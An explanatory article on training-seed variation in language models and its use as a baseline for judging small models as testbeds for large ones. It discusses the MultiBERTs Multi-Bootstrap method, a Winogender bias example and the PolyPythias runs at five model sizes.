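# Variation between training seeds as a baseline for judging whether small language models stand in for large ones

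## What a training seed changes and why it matters for small test models

A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training a neural network, chiefly the network's starting values and the order of its training data. Two language models trained with the same data, code and settings but different seeds will score somewhat differently on tests and may differ in other ways too. Since nothing of substance changed between the two training runs, researchers who study small language models to learn about large ones can use this difference to judge how big a gap between a small model and a large one must be before it needs explaining.

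### Where chance enters

A language model is a neural network that gives probabilities for the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It computes them from its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A very small model has tens of millions of weights, and a very large one has hundreds of billions. At the start of training, the weights encode nothing about language. For each batch of text, the training program computes the loss, a measure of how low a probability the model gave the tokens that actually came next. It then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves each one a little. Training a model in Pythia, a public family of models often used for experiments, takes 143,000 of these steps and about 300 billion tokens. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated this training with nine new seeds at each of five model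 sizes.

Computers get their random choices from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed gives the same sequence. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022), the seed typically determines a network's initial weights, and often also which training examples go into which batch and which units dropout switches off. Dropout sets some of the network's internal outputs to zero at random during training to guard against overfitting (*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, 2022).

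The weights need random starting values because units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an older kind of model that learns by filling in masked words, twenty-five times. They drew the starting weights from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02.

The seed changes how the training data is divided as well as its order. A model reads text in windows of fixed length, but documents vary in length, so the program joins documents together and cuts the result into windows. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the steps for their own model: the seed determines which source (web, code, mathematics) supplies the next document and how the documents within each source are ordered, and the program then cuts the joined text every 4,097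 tokens. A new seed moves all the cuts. Van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" for the same reason, as no two of their seeds produce the same set of windows.

The seed does not control one source of randomness, the order in which a computer adds numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines them can vary. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) held every other aspect of training constant and still found that weights diverged between runs within 100 steps on graphics processors, while runs on an ordinary processor came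 out identical. Engineers can suppress the effect, but this makes training somewhat slower. Donaghy and colleagues built their model so that anyone can replay a training step bit for bit, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. Such methods make a single run repeatable but don't show what a second seed would have produced.

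In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times per condition, varying one source of randomness at a time. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when only the low-level arithmetic varied. When all of them varied together, it was 0.26. They found the same pattern in a small language model. They then changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format can represent, and this produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources together. The type of disturbance hardly matters because training amplifies even the smallest one.

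More recent language-model results also suggest that changing only the starting weights or only the data order produces substantial variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs per condition for a model with 300 million parameters (weights). The standard deviation in loss was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 for the weights alone and 0.0072 for the data order alone. Five runs give a standard deviation only to within about a third, so the differences between these figures are too small to be meaningful. At 1.3 billion parameters, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy still varied substantially between seeds that shared a data order. However, in very short trainings of image classifiers, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured 25 to 40% less variance from any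 single source than from all of them together. A study that varies only the starting weights may therefore understate the spread somewhat.

### One model, or the procedure behind it

A run is one complete training from one seed. The training procedure is everything that stays the same between seeds: the architecture, data, objective, and hyperparameters (settings researchers choose in advance, such as the learning rate). A single trained model is one sample from the models the procedure can produce.

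Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, one particular set of weights, from the procedure that produced it. A researcher can show that one copy of BERT resolves pronouns along the lines of gender stereotypes by testing that copy. But one copy is weak evidence that training BERT on the same data generally produces models that do so, because that claim also covers runs nobody has carried out. How weak the evidence is depends on the procedure. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary training recipe that differed only in starting weights and data order. Only five converged to working models, so a researcher who could afford only one run could have gotten either result.

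Researchers who compare two architectures often train each with several seeds and compare the two sets of scores. Bethard calls this risky because the models an architecture can yield include those trained with every learning rate and batch size, and runs that differ only in seed cover a small, biased part of that range. His objection seems right for claims about architectures. A claim about one fully specified training procedure is narrower, since only the seed is left to vary. For any broader claim, the objection implies that the uncertainty is at least as large as the spread between seeds.

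Most published findings still rest on a single training run because repeated runs cost too much. Each of the twenty-five BERT trainings took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, for a model that is tiny by present standards. Researchers who cannot afford this download somebody else's weights, so most of the literature on such models describes a handful of released copies, as Sellam and colleagues observe. Bethard read 85 articles on language processing from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned random seeds and found that 24 used one fixed seed. He thinks the true share is higher, since authors who never mention a seed have probably used only one.

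Recent work on new training methods still tends to use few seeds. *SPICE* (2026) uses one seed per configuration and spends its budget on tuning hyperparameters instead. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) runs three seeds for nearly all its pretraining comparisons, up to 3.1 billion parameters, and describes independent replication as uncommon at that scale. Researchers also repeat runs more often for small models than for large ones. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses three to five seeds per size in its controlled experiments up to 64 million parameters, and one to three at 163 and 431 million. This makes it harder to compare small models with large ones, because the comparison needs repeated runs of both.

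### Small models as testbeds

A testbed is a small or simplified model that researchers study in place of a large one. Developers rely on testbeds because trying every candidate data set or training method at full size would cost too much. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice as measuring at a small scale and hoping that the trend holds. Academic researchers often have no alternative. Van der Wal and colleagues, for example, stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked computing power, and they released their runs for people who could not train models even that large.

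A testbed is faithful for a stated result when that result transfers, meaning that it also holds in the larger model. Suppose that removing duplicate documents from the training data raises a small model's score by 2 points. The direction of the effect transfers if the large model's score also rises, and its size transfers if the rise is about 2 points. Its distribution over seeds transfers if the effect varies from run to run in the same way. Its mechanism transfers if the same internal change produces the gain in both models. A researcher choosing between data sets may need only the direction, but explaining the inner workings of a large model requires the mechanism, and a matching score is weak evidence that the mechanism transfers.

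Faithfulness therefore has to be judged for each result, not for a model as a whole. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws information from, across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps at every size, but their position in the network varied much more. The smallest Pythia is thus a reasonable guide to roughly when these heads appear, but a poor guide to their position in the network.

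Even the format of a test can affect how much can be learned from small models' scores. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in starting weights. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models averaged 25.9% in the standard format, where guessing gives 25%. When they were scored instead on how probable they found the text of each answer, with no lettered options, they averaged 37.5% on the same questions. An experimenter comparing data sets could have learned something from the second format, but almost nothing from the first because scores were so close to chance.

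### The seed baseline

The seed spread of a measured quantity is how much it varies among runs that differ only in seed, usually expressed as a standard deviation. The seed baseline is the seed spread used as a reference for judging differences between model sizes.

Suppose a small model scores 60 on some test and a large one scores 63, with one run of each. Suppose also that, at both sizes, scores from runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between a small run and a large run then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 points, and the observed gap is more than four times that. Seed variation alone is very unlikely to produce a gap this large, so the researcher may conclude that the two sizes score differently, but only on this test. The small model could still match the large one on other results, such as which of two data sets gives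 the better score.

If the standard deviation is instead 4 points, differences between runs of one size have a standard deviation of about 5.7. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 3 points or more would then appear about six times in ten even if size made no difference. The researcher can't conclude from such a gap that the sizes differ or that they agree. Wrongly concluding that they agree is the easier mistake, because "no detectable difference" seems to support using the testbed. A true difference of 6 points could also produce the same data, and only more runs can show whether there is one.

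Both situations occur in actual studies, though these compare training data rather than model sizes. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each corpus. The mean scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and every run on the better corpus beat every run on the other. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from a first phase of training on artificial strings. Over three seeds, the average task score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, while the score of the model trained without the first phase varied by 1.6 points between seeds. These runs support the claim that the first phase raises the average score, but they don't show whether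 it helps or harms grammar.

### Noise from the test and from the checkpoint

Published error bars often measure the uncertainty from using a finite set of test questions, not the variation between seeds. A fresh set from the same source would give the same model a slightly different score. Madaan and colleagues report the usual 95% interval for this uncertainty beside the seed spread and note that the seed spread is generally smaller. But a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the two figures are not directly comparable. After converting the intervals to standard errors, which source of noise is larger depends on the test. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference with 10,042 questions, the seed spread is 0.21 points and the standard error is about 0.47. On Big Bench Hard, the seed spread is 0.87 and the standard error is about 0.55. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*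 (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. Neither measure can replace the other. All runs answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score together and the seed spread does not show it, while a longer test reduces the standard error but not the differences between seeds.

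Scores also depend on the choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of their 1-billion-parameter models, Heineman and colleagues saw accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, vary over a range of 1.7 points. They also found that benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints tend to vary more between seeds, and they recommend checkpoint variation as a measure of noise because it requires no extra training. This is a sensible way to find noisy benchmarks but a doubtful replacement for training several seeds. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* treats checkpoints as repeated measurements of one run, and more checkpoints from an unlucky run would not correct for the bad luck. A compromise that needs less compute than separate seeds has a similar weakness. *Metadata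 Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model nine-tenths of the way through training, finished it three times on different data, and found that the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Those three models share most of their training, so three separate seeds would probably have spread further.

The usefulness of the seed baseline for judging small models as testbeds depends on the answers to two questions. The first is whether a result that appears in some seeds but not others at one size can still transfer to a larger model. One formal argument concludes that it cannot. The second is how many seeds are needed at each size to support a claim that a testbed is or is not faithful.

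## The MultiBERTs study of twenty-five trainings of one model

Answering either question requires estimating how far the average over a few seeds may be from the average over all possible seeds. In 2021, Sellam and colleagues developed a method for doing this and tried it on their twenty-five trainings of BERT, which they named the MultiBERTs. They presented the work in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and later seed studies followed their method.

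### The twenty-five runs

Each run trained BERT-Base, a network with 12 layers and about 110 million weights, on a collection of books and the English Wikipedia. Training took two million steps, with 256 sequences of text per step. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the runs can't show how much of the spread in results comes from each. One run used about 1,728 chip-hours, and the whole set about 43,000. For each of five runs, the researchers also released 28 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that.

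The original BERT was trained for only one million steps. At one million steps, the new models matched it on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, but did worse on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. At two million, they matched it on GLUE and beat it on SQuAD. Since neither setting reproduced the original's results on both, the MultiBERTs are samples from a similar but not identical training procedure, and their spread measures how much results vary under the new procedure.

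### How the Multi-Bootstrap works

The results can be arranged in a table with a row for each question and a column for each seed. With 25 seeds and 720 questions, the table would have 18,000 cells. Treating these as independent observations would make the standard error far too small, because cells in the same column share a training run and those in the same row share a question.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed tables of this kind, such as film ratings with customers as rows and films as columns. In his model, each cell is the sum of an overall mean, a row effect, a column effect and some noise of its own. For a complete table of test items and seeds, the variance of the overall average is then

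σ²(seed) / number of seeds + σ²(item) / number of items + σ²(cell) / (seeds × items).

The first term is the part that a longer test cannot reduce.

Sellam and colleagues want to know θ, the average score over all possible seeds on an unlimited supply of test items. They have n seeds and a finite test, so they estimate θ by the plain average of the n observed scores:

estimate of θ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n,

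where L₁ is the first run's score on the test, and so on. To find the likely error of this estimate, they use a bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the data at hand as a substitute for collecting new data. Their version, the Multi-Bootstrap, goes as follows for 25 seeds:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some seeds come up more than once and others not at all.
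2. Separately, draw as many test items as the test contains, again with replacement.
3. Compute each drawn run's score on the drawn items, and average these scores over the drawn runs.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times. Sellam and colleagues use 1,000 repetitions.
5. Look at how far the 1,000 averages scatter around the original estimate. Their standard deviation is the standard error of that estimate.

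To test whether one procedure scores higher than another, researchers calculate the difference between the two average scores in each repetition. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which this difference has the opposite sign to the one claimed. If the researchers fine-tuned each model several times, they average the scores from those runs within each seed. Fine-tuning one model a hundred times gives a precise score for that model but doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds.

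Owen's method also resamples rows and columns separately. He cites a proof that no bootstrap can get the variance exactly right for such tables. His method's estimate is close when the table has many rows and many columns, though slightly too high because it counts the cell noise about three times. The excess matters little in a large table, where cell noise is the smallest of the three variance terms.

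### Paired, unpaired and fixed-baseline designs

The resampling differs slightly depending on the comparison. In a paired design, the researcher applies a treatment to each existing model, so each seed has a score before and after. Each repetition uses the same sample of seeds and items for both sets of scores. If seeds that score high before treatment also tend to score high after it, the variation common to both scores cancels out of the difference, and the researcher can detect a fairly small effect even when scores vary widely between seeds.

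An unpaired design applies when the two groups of models have no such link, for example because their architectures differ. The researcher draws seeds separately for each group but uses the same test items for both. This assumes that the seed errors of the two groups are uncorrelated. If the true correlation is positive, the method overstates the error, and Sellam and colleagues see little reason to expect a negative correlation. A comparison between several small runs and several large runs is unpaired, since the same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes.

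Often only one training run of the large model is available. Resampling a single run returns the same run every time, so a bootstrap would show no variation between seeds for the large model, which is certainly wrong. The fixed-baseline design avoids this by treating the large model's score as a fixed number, as a researcher might treat a published figure for human performance. The researcher resamples only the small model's seeds and the test items, then reports where the large model's score falls relative to the results. The conclusion applies only to that large model, not to the procedure that produced it, and Sellam and colleagues advise reading such comparisons conservatively.

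A model's score can differ significantly from the average over many seeds and still be within the normal range for a single run. On SQuAD 2.0, the average MultiBERTs score beat the original BERT by between 1.9 and 2.9 points (a 95% interval), with p below 0.001. The MultiBERTs paper offers this as support for the claim that its training procedure outperforms the original one. But the interval describes the average of 25 runs, which is much steadier than any single run. Suppose single runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Leaving aside noise from the test items, the average of 25 would have a standard error of 0.1, so an ordinary run 0.5 points from that average would be five standard errors away.

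To test a claim about procedures, one should compare the large or original model with the spread of individual runs. The original BERT scored below all 25 MultiBERTs on SQuAD. If its procedure were no different from theirs, it would have had a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4%, of coming last. That is some evidence that the procedures differ, though much weaker than the p-value suggests.

### The gender-bias example

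Sellam and colleagues' main example concerns coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote Winogender, a test for gender bias in this task with 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic. In its partner, the paramedic does so "even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Replacing "she" with "he" should change neither answer.

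For each occupation, the bias score is the percentage of cases in which the system links female pronouns to the occupation, minus the percentage for male pronouns. The bias correlation, r, measures how closely these 60 scores follow the percentage of women in each occupation, according to US labour statistics. A value near 0 means that the scores don't follow those percentages, and a value near 1 means that they follow them closely.

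Rudinger and colleagues warn that the measure can demonstrate bias but not prove its absence. *WinoPron* (2024) objects that it covers only "he" and "she" and treats different grammatical cases of a pronoun as equivalent. These objections concern what r means more than how much it varies between seeds.

BERT doesn't resolve pronouns by itself, so Sellam and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on top of each pretrained BERT, five times per BERT. Accuracy on Winogender barely depended on which BERT they used, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. But r ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.7, and a single BERT's accuracy did not predict where in that range its r would fall.

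Some of that range comes from the small network on top, which has a seed of its own. To separate its effect from that of the BERT's seed, the researchers averaged the five values for each BERT. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, while averages of five values drawn at random, regardless of which BERT they came from, had a standard deviation of only 0.05. Most of the variation therefore comes from the BERT's seed. As a check, the researchers trained 25 small networks on each of five BERTs. Seed 0 averaged 0.368 and seed 1 averaged 0.571, a difference too large for variation among the small networks to explain (p = 0.009).

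This spread affects how to interpret an earlier result. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the same correlation in one released BERT at each of four sizes. The correlation was 0.28 at 29 million weights, 0.28 at 42 million, 0.43 at 110 million and 0.37 at 334 million, and the paper concluded there was no systematic trend. Its error bars, between 0.03 and 0.08, reflect only five retrainings of the small network.

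All four values fall well inside the range that seeds alone produce at 110 million weights. If the seed spread were 0.11 at every size and size made no difference, the highest and lowest of four single runs would typically lie about 0.23 apart, which is more than the observed gap of 0.15. Four single runs therefore can't show whether bias depends on size, and a moderate trend would have gone undetected.

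Webster and colleagues were more struck by the results for ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses weights between layers. The smaller version scored 0.28 and the larger 0.50, with identical accuracy. But if ALBERT's seeds vary as much as BERT's, single runs of the two versions would differ by at least 0.22 about one time in six even if there were no true difference between them.

### Does training on gender-swapped text reduce the bias?

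Webster and colleagues had also prepared training text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns to weaken the link between gender and occupation. Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 BERTs for another 50,000 steps on this text. Afterwards r ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps the original range. Someone who compared one untreated BERT with a treated BERT from another seed could easily conclude that the treatment increases bias.

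The paired design removes this problem because it compares each BERT with its own treated version. The average r fell by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001, meaning that about one repetition in 1,000 showed no reduction). Accuracy moved from 62.6% to 62.3%, well within the noise (p = 0.210). The researchers report no control group that had another 50,000 steps on ordinary text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the swapped pronouns from that of the extra training, although the extra steps lengthen training by only 2.5%.

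They then asked whether it helps to use the swapped text from the start, and trained 25 new BERTs on it for the full two million steps. These have no counterparts among the earlier models, so the comparison is unpaired. The new models averaged 0.192, against 0.256 for the models with 50,000 extra steps. (The second figure was 0.261 in the paired analysis, which used its own resamples.) Sellam and colleagues ran the test three times, with different sources of error:

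| What the bootstrap resampled | Difference in r | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The test items here are the 60 occupations, since each contributes one bias score to the correlation. The estimated difference is nearly the same in every row, but the p-value varies greatly.

Resampling only the seeds treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest. The p-value of 0.005 is good evidence that training from scratch gives a lower r on these 60, but the result might differ for other occupations. Resampling only the occupations treats the 50 trained models as the only ones of interest. The p-value of 0.053 concerns whether these models would still differ on new occupations, not whether new seeds would give similar results. A general claim that training from scratch reduces bias more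 requires resampling both, and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.132).

The p-values also show roughly where the uncertainty comes from. If the errors follow a bell curve, the three rows correspond to standard errors of about 0.057, 0.027 and 0.041, so the 60 occupations contributed more uncertainty than the 25 seeds did. Even with unlimited seeds, a difference of this size would have a p-value of around 0.05, so money for further work would be better spent on more occupations than on more training runs.

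The right row depends on the question. A researcher can resample only the seeds to test whether a small model gets the same score as a large one on a fixed benchmark. But to say that the two sizes are equally biased in general, the researcher has to resample the benchmark items too.

The models trained from scratch had 20 masked words to fill in per sequence, while the original MultiBERTs had up to 80. This change could account for part of any difference in r, and resampling would not reveal its effect.

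### Where the method stops being reliable

Sellam and colleagues prove that the Multi-Bootstrap gives the right distribution of errors in the limit, as the numbers of seeds and test items grow in fixed proportion. They don't establish how quickly it converges, so the theorem guarantees nothing for 25 seeds, let alone five. It also covers only scores that are averages over test items, such as accuracy. The bias correlation isn't such an average, so the p-values above rely on their conjecture that the result extends to other well-behaved measures. That seems likely for a correlation, which is a smooth function of averages.

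With few seeds, a plain bootstrap underestimates the variance of the mean score. Take n scores with mean m, and let Q be the sum of their squared distances from m. A score drawn at random from these n has variance Q/n, so the average of n such draws has variance Q/n². But the n scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so Q/n underestimates the variance between seeds. The usual correction divides Q by n − 1 instead of n, which gives Q/(n(n − 1)) as the variance of the average. The bootstrap figure is (n − 1)/n times this, so it is 20% too low with five seeds and 4% too low with 25.

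The standard error is the square root of the variance, so with five seeds it is about 11% too small. Confidence intervals are less accurate still. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates that a simple 95% bootstrap interval from five observations misses the true value 7.7% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%, because the standard error is too small and the interval also ignores uncertainty in the standard deviation. With 20 observations, the figure is 3.6%. In an unpaired comparison, the shortfall in the standard error depends on the size of each group, so it is as large for five runs against five as for five alone. The Multi-Bootstrap's seed term has this weakness regardless of the number of test examples.

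Sellam and colleagues used five seeds to compare one million steps of training with two million, since they had saved checkpoints for only five runs. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, with p below 0.001. On RTE, a similar task, it rose by more, from 64.4% to 65.5%, but with p = 0.141. The MNLI p-value looks too low. If training longer made no difference, each seed would be equally likely to go up or down, and all five would go up one time in 32, or about 3%. A p-value far below that depends on assumptions about the shape of the seed distribution that can't be checked with five runs. A later section works out how many seeds a claim needs, given the size of the effect and the spread between seeds.

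The MultiBERTs also share a single architecture and a single size, 110 million weights. At that size, r can vary widely between seeds while accuracy stays almost constant, but the study does not show whether the spread is wider or narrower in larger models.

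## The PolyPythias study of ten seeds at each of five model sizes

Researchers need repeated runs at several model sizes to find out whether the seed spread changes with size. Van der Wal and colleagues presented such a set, PolyPythias, at ICLR in 2025. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One run at each size is the original Pythia model, which counts as seed 0, and the other nine are new.

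### The fifty runs

The researchers trained every run on the Pile, a collection of English text from 22 sources, including research papers, web pages, books and computer code. They saved 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

The models differ in size more than their names indicate. Much of a small language model consists of two tables, one that turns tokens into vectors (lists of numbers) and one that turns vectors into token probabilities. EleutherAI, the research group that built Pythia, gives the number of weights outside these tables in its *Pythia-14M* release notes. By that count, the largest model is about 250 times the size of the smallest, compared with 29 times going by the sizes in their names.

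| Model | Weights outside the token tables | Layers | Width | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.2 million | 6 | 128 | 0.001 |
| 31M | 4.7 million | 6 | 256 | 0.001 |
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 302.3 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 |

Width is the length of the vector passed between layers, and the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. A difference between the 70M and 410M models could come from depth, width or learning rate, and these runs can't separate their effects.

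The nine new seeds change both the starting weights and the data order, but the release also includes six runs at 160M that change only one of these. According to EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, three have new data orders with the starting weights fixed, and three have new starting weights with the data order fixed. Van der Wal and colleagues list these runs in an appendix but don't report separate results for them. With seed 0 included, each group has four runs, which is enough to estimate a standard deviation only to within about 40%. Comparing the groups could therefore reveal a large difference between the two sources of randomness, but not a moderate one.

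At the 14M and 31M sizes, part of any gap between seed 0 and the other seeds may come from differences in training data. Until 27 February 2026, the download page for the 14M model held the wrong version, trained on a copy of the Pile without its repeated documents. The same correction appears on the page for EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M*. Van der Wal and colleagues published before that date, so their seed 0 at both sizes was probably trained on different data from seeds 1 to 9.

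### Similar scores but different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. On four of them, including ARC Challenge and the pronoun test WinoGrande, no model size did better than guessing. The other four were ARC Easy and SciQ (school science), PIQA (everyday physics) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). On these, larger models scored higher, and scores at each size were close across seeds, with two exceptions at 410M.

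The paper's graphs show the median run and the range covered by the middle half of the runs. Two bad runs out of ten barely affect either, so these graphs describe the typical spread well but would not reveal an occasional failure.

The researchers also checked whether the runs gave the same answers. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

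Observed agreement is the share of questions on which two runs choose the same answer. Chance agreement is the share on which they would agree if each run chose each option as often as it actually does, but independently of the other run. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with seed 0 of the same size. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training.

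If each question has four options and the runs choose each option equally often, two runs agree on 25% of the questions by chance. A κ of 0.5 then means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions and give different answers to the other 37.5%.

Two runs can disagree this much and still get the same score. Suppose each answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both runs right | 375 |
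| Only the first run right | 125 |
| Only the second run right | 125 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 250 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 125 |

The runs agree on 375 + 250 = 625 questions, which gives a κ of 0.5, and both score 50%. Their scores would stay close even if chance decided which run got each of the 250 contested questions right, because most of the disagreements would cancel out in the average. The gap between the two totals would have a standard deviation of √250, or about 16 questions, which is 1.6 points.

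So an average score from one small run says a good deal about other runs of the same procedure, but its answer to a particular question says much less. The same caution applies to comparisons between sizes. If a small and a large model disagree on a third of the questions, they differ no more than two seeds of one model might. (A later section makes this comparison with next-token probabilities, which register differences that a choice among four options conceals.)

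Models can show high agreement without having learned the same things. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arises because all the models at first choose the same wrong default answer. They also measured how well each run agreed with its own final checkpoint. This agreement reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until about step 10,000 and then rose. So at step 10,000, a run matched its own final answers about as well as two finished runs with different seeds match each other.

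Three tests of gender gave less stable results. Scores on the two that measure bias varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to small or poorly made benchmarks than to real differences in bias. They may be right, but in the MultiBERTs most of the variation in measured bias came from the pretraining seed. A bootstrap over both seeds and test items would help to separate the two explanations.

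### Similar learning curves at every size

The researchers examined the models' internal vectors with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's vector for a word and tries to predict some property of the word, such as its part of speech. If a simple probe succeeds, the vector contains that information in an accessible form. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven tasks, from grammatical relations to sentiment, at checkpoints throughout training. They took three measurements:

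- Macro-F1 scores the probe's predictions and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.
- The codelength ratio compares how compactly the correct labels can be encoded using the trained model's vectors and using those of an untrained model. A ratio near 0 means that training has made the information much easier to extract.
- The subspace angle measures how far the directions a probe relies on have turned since the previous checkpoint, from 0° to 90°.

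Each of the three measures followed a similar course across model sizes. Macro-F1 and the codelength ratio began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off around step 10,000. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20°.

For each metric, the researchers joined the values from all tasks and checkpoints into one series per model size, then correlated the series for each pair of sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angle. They conclude that the stability of representations in small models is "strongly indicative" of their stability in larger ones.

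Learning curves can correlate strongly even when they differ in important ways. Suppose a large model scores 10, 10, 20, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 at eight checkpoints, and a small one scores 10, 10, 15, 30, 45, 50, 46 and 42. The correlation is 0.99, although the small model ends 28 points lower and is getting worse. It is this high mainly because both curves start flat and climb over the same period. Joining seven tasks into one series can raise the correlation further, because a task that is hard for every model lowers all their scores at the same points in the series.

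The learning rate can also explain the angle. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angle roughly follows the learning rate, which rises for about the first 2,000 steps and then declines, on the same schedule at every size. Larger steps move the weights further, so the angles could rise and fall together even if the models were learning quite different things.

Researchers usually hope that effects will transfer, such as the gain from a cleaner data set or the harm from removing a component. An average learning curve doesn't compare models with and without such a change. Two model sizes could have perfectly correlated curves even if a change to the data helped one and hurt the other. The correlations do support the idea that the rough timing of learning transfers, which is useful for deciding which checkpoints of a larger model to examine.

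Even the final values of these metrics differ between sizes. On tasks that depend on meaning, such as recognising names or sentiment, the 160M and 410M models ended with codelength ratios 5 to 10 points lower than those of the smaller models. The sizes ended close together on grammatical tasks.

### The late fall in the smaller models

In PolyPythias, accuracy dropped between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 in the 14M, 31M, 70M and 160M models, most of all in the smallest, but not in the 410M model. The drop appears in the median over ten runs, so one unlucky seed can't explain it. Probe scores on most tasks were also unstable at the smaller sizes.

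A researcher with only the 14M runs might well have concluded that models of this kind get worse with long training, and cited ten seeds as support. The trend at 410M was the opposite. More seeds at 14M would not have revealed this, because they only make the estimate for 14M more precise.

Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the fall to saturation, a problem that earlier researchers had described in small models. The 14M model has to convert a vector of 128 numbers into probabilities for about 50,000 tokens. A vector that short can express only some of the probability patterns that real text requires. According to this account, that limitation eventually makes performance worse. The 410M model uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, which can express a much wider range of patterns.

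If this is correct, a researcher could use width to predict which models will decline. But the three smallest models were also trained with more than three times the learning rate of the 410M model. And since every run uses the same 300 billion tokens, the 14M model gets about 21,000 tokens per weight, while the 410M model gets about 740. The released runs can't rule out that the larger model might also decline with longer training.

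### Two failed runs at 410 million parameters

The runs are generally stable, except for seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. Their training loss, which normally declines, has sudden spikes, and their benchmark scores drop abruptly during training. No other run in the study has such spikes.

Both failed runs at 410M followed the same procedure as the eight that trained normally, so seed 0 alone would not have revealed the problem, and neither would the forty runs at smaller sizes, none of which failed. If two failures were randomly distributed among fifty runs, both would be at 410M about 4% of the time, so there is moderate evidence that this size is less stable than the others. But the failure rate at 410M is still very uncertain, since two failures in ten runs give a 95% interval of about 3% to 56%.

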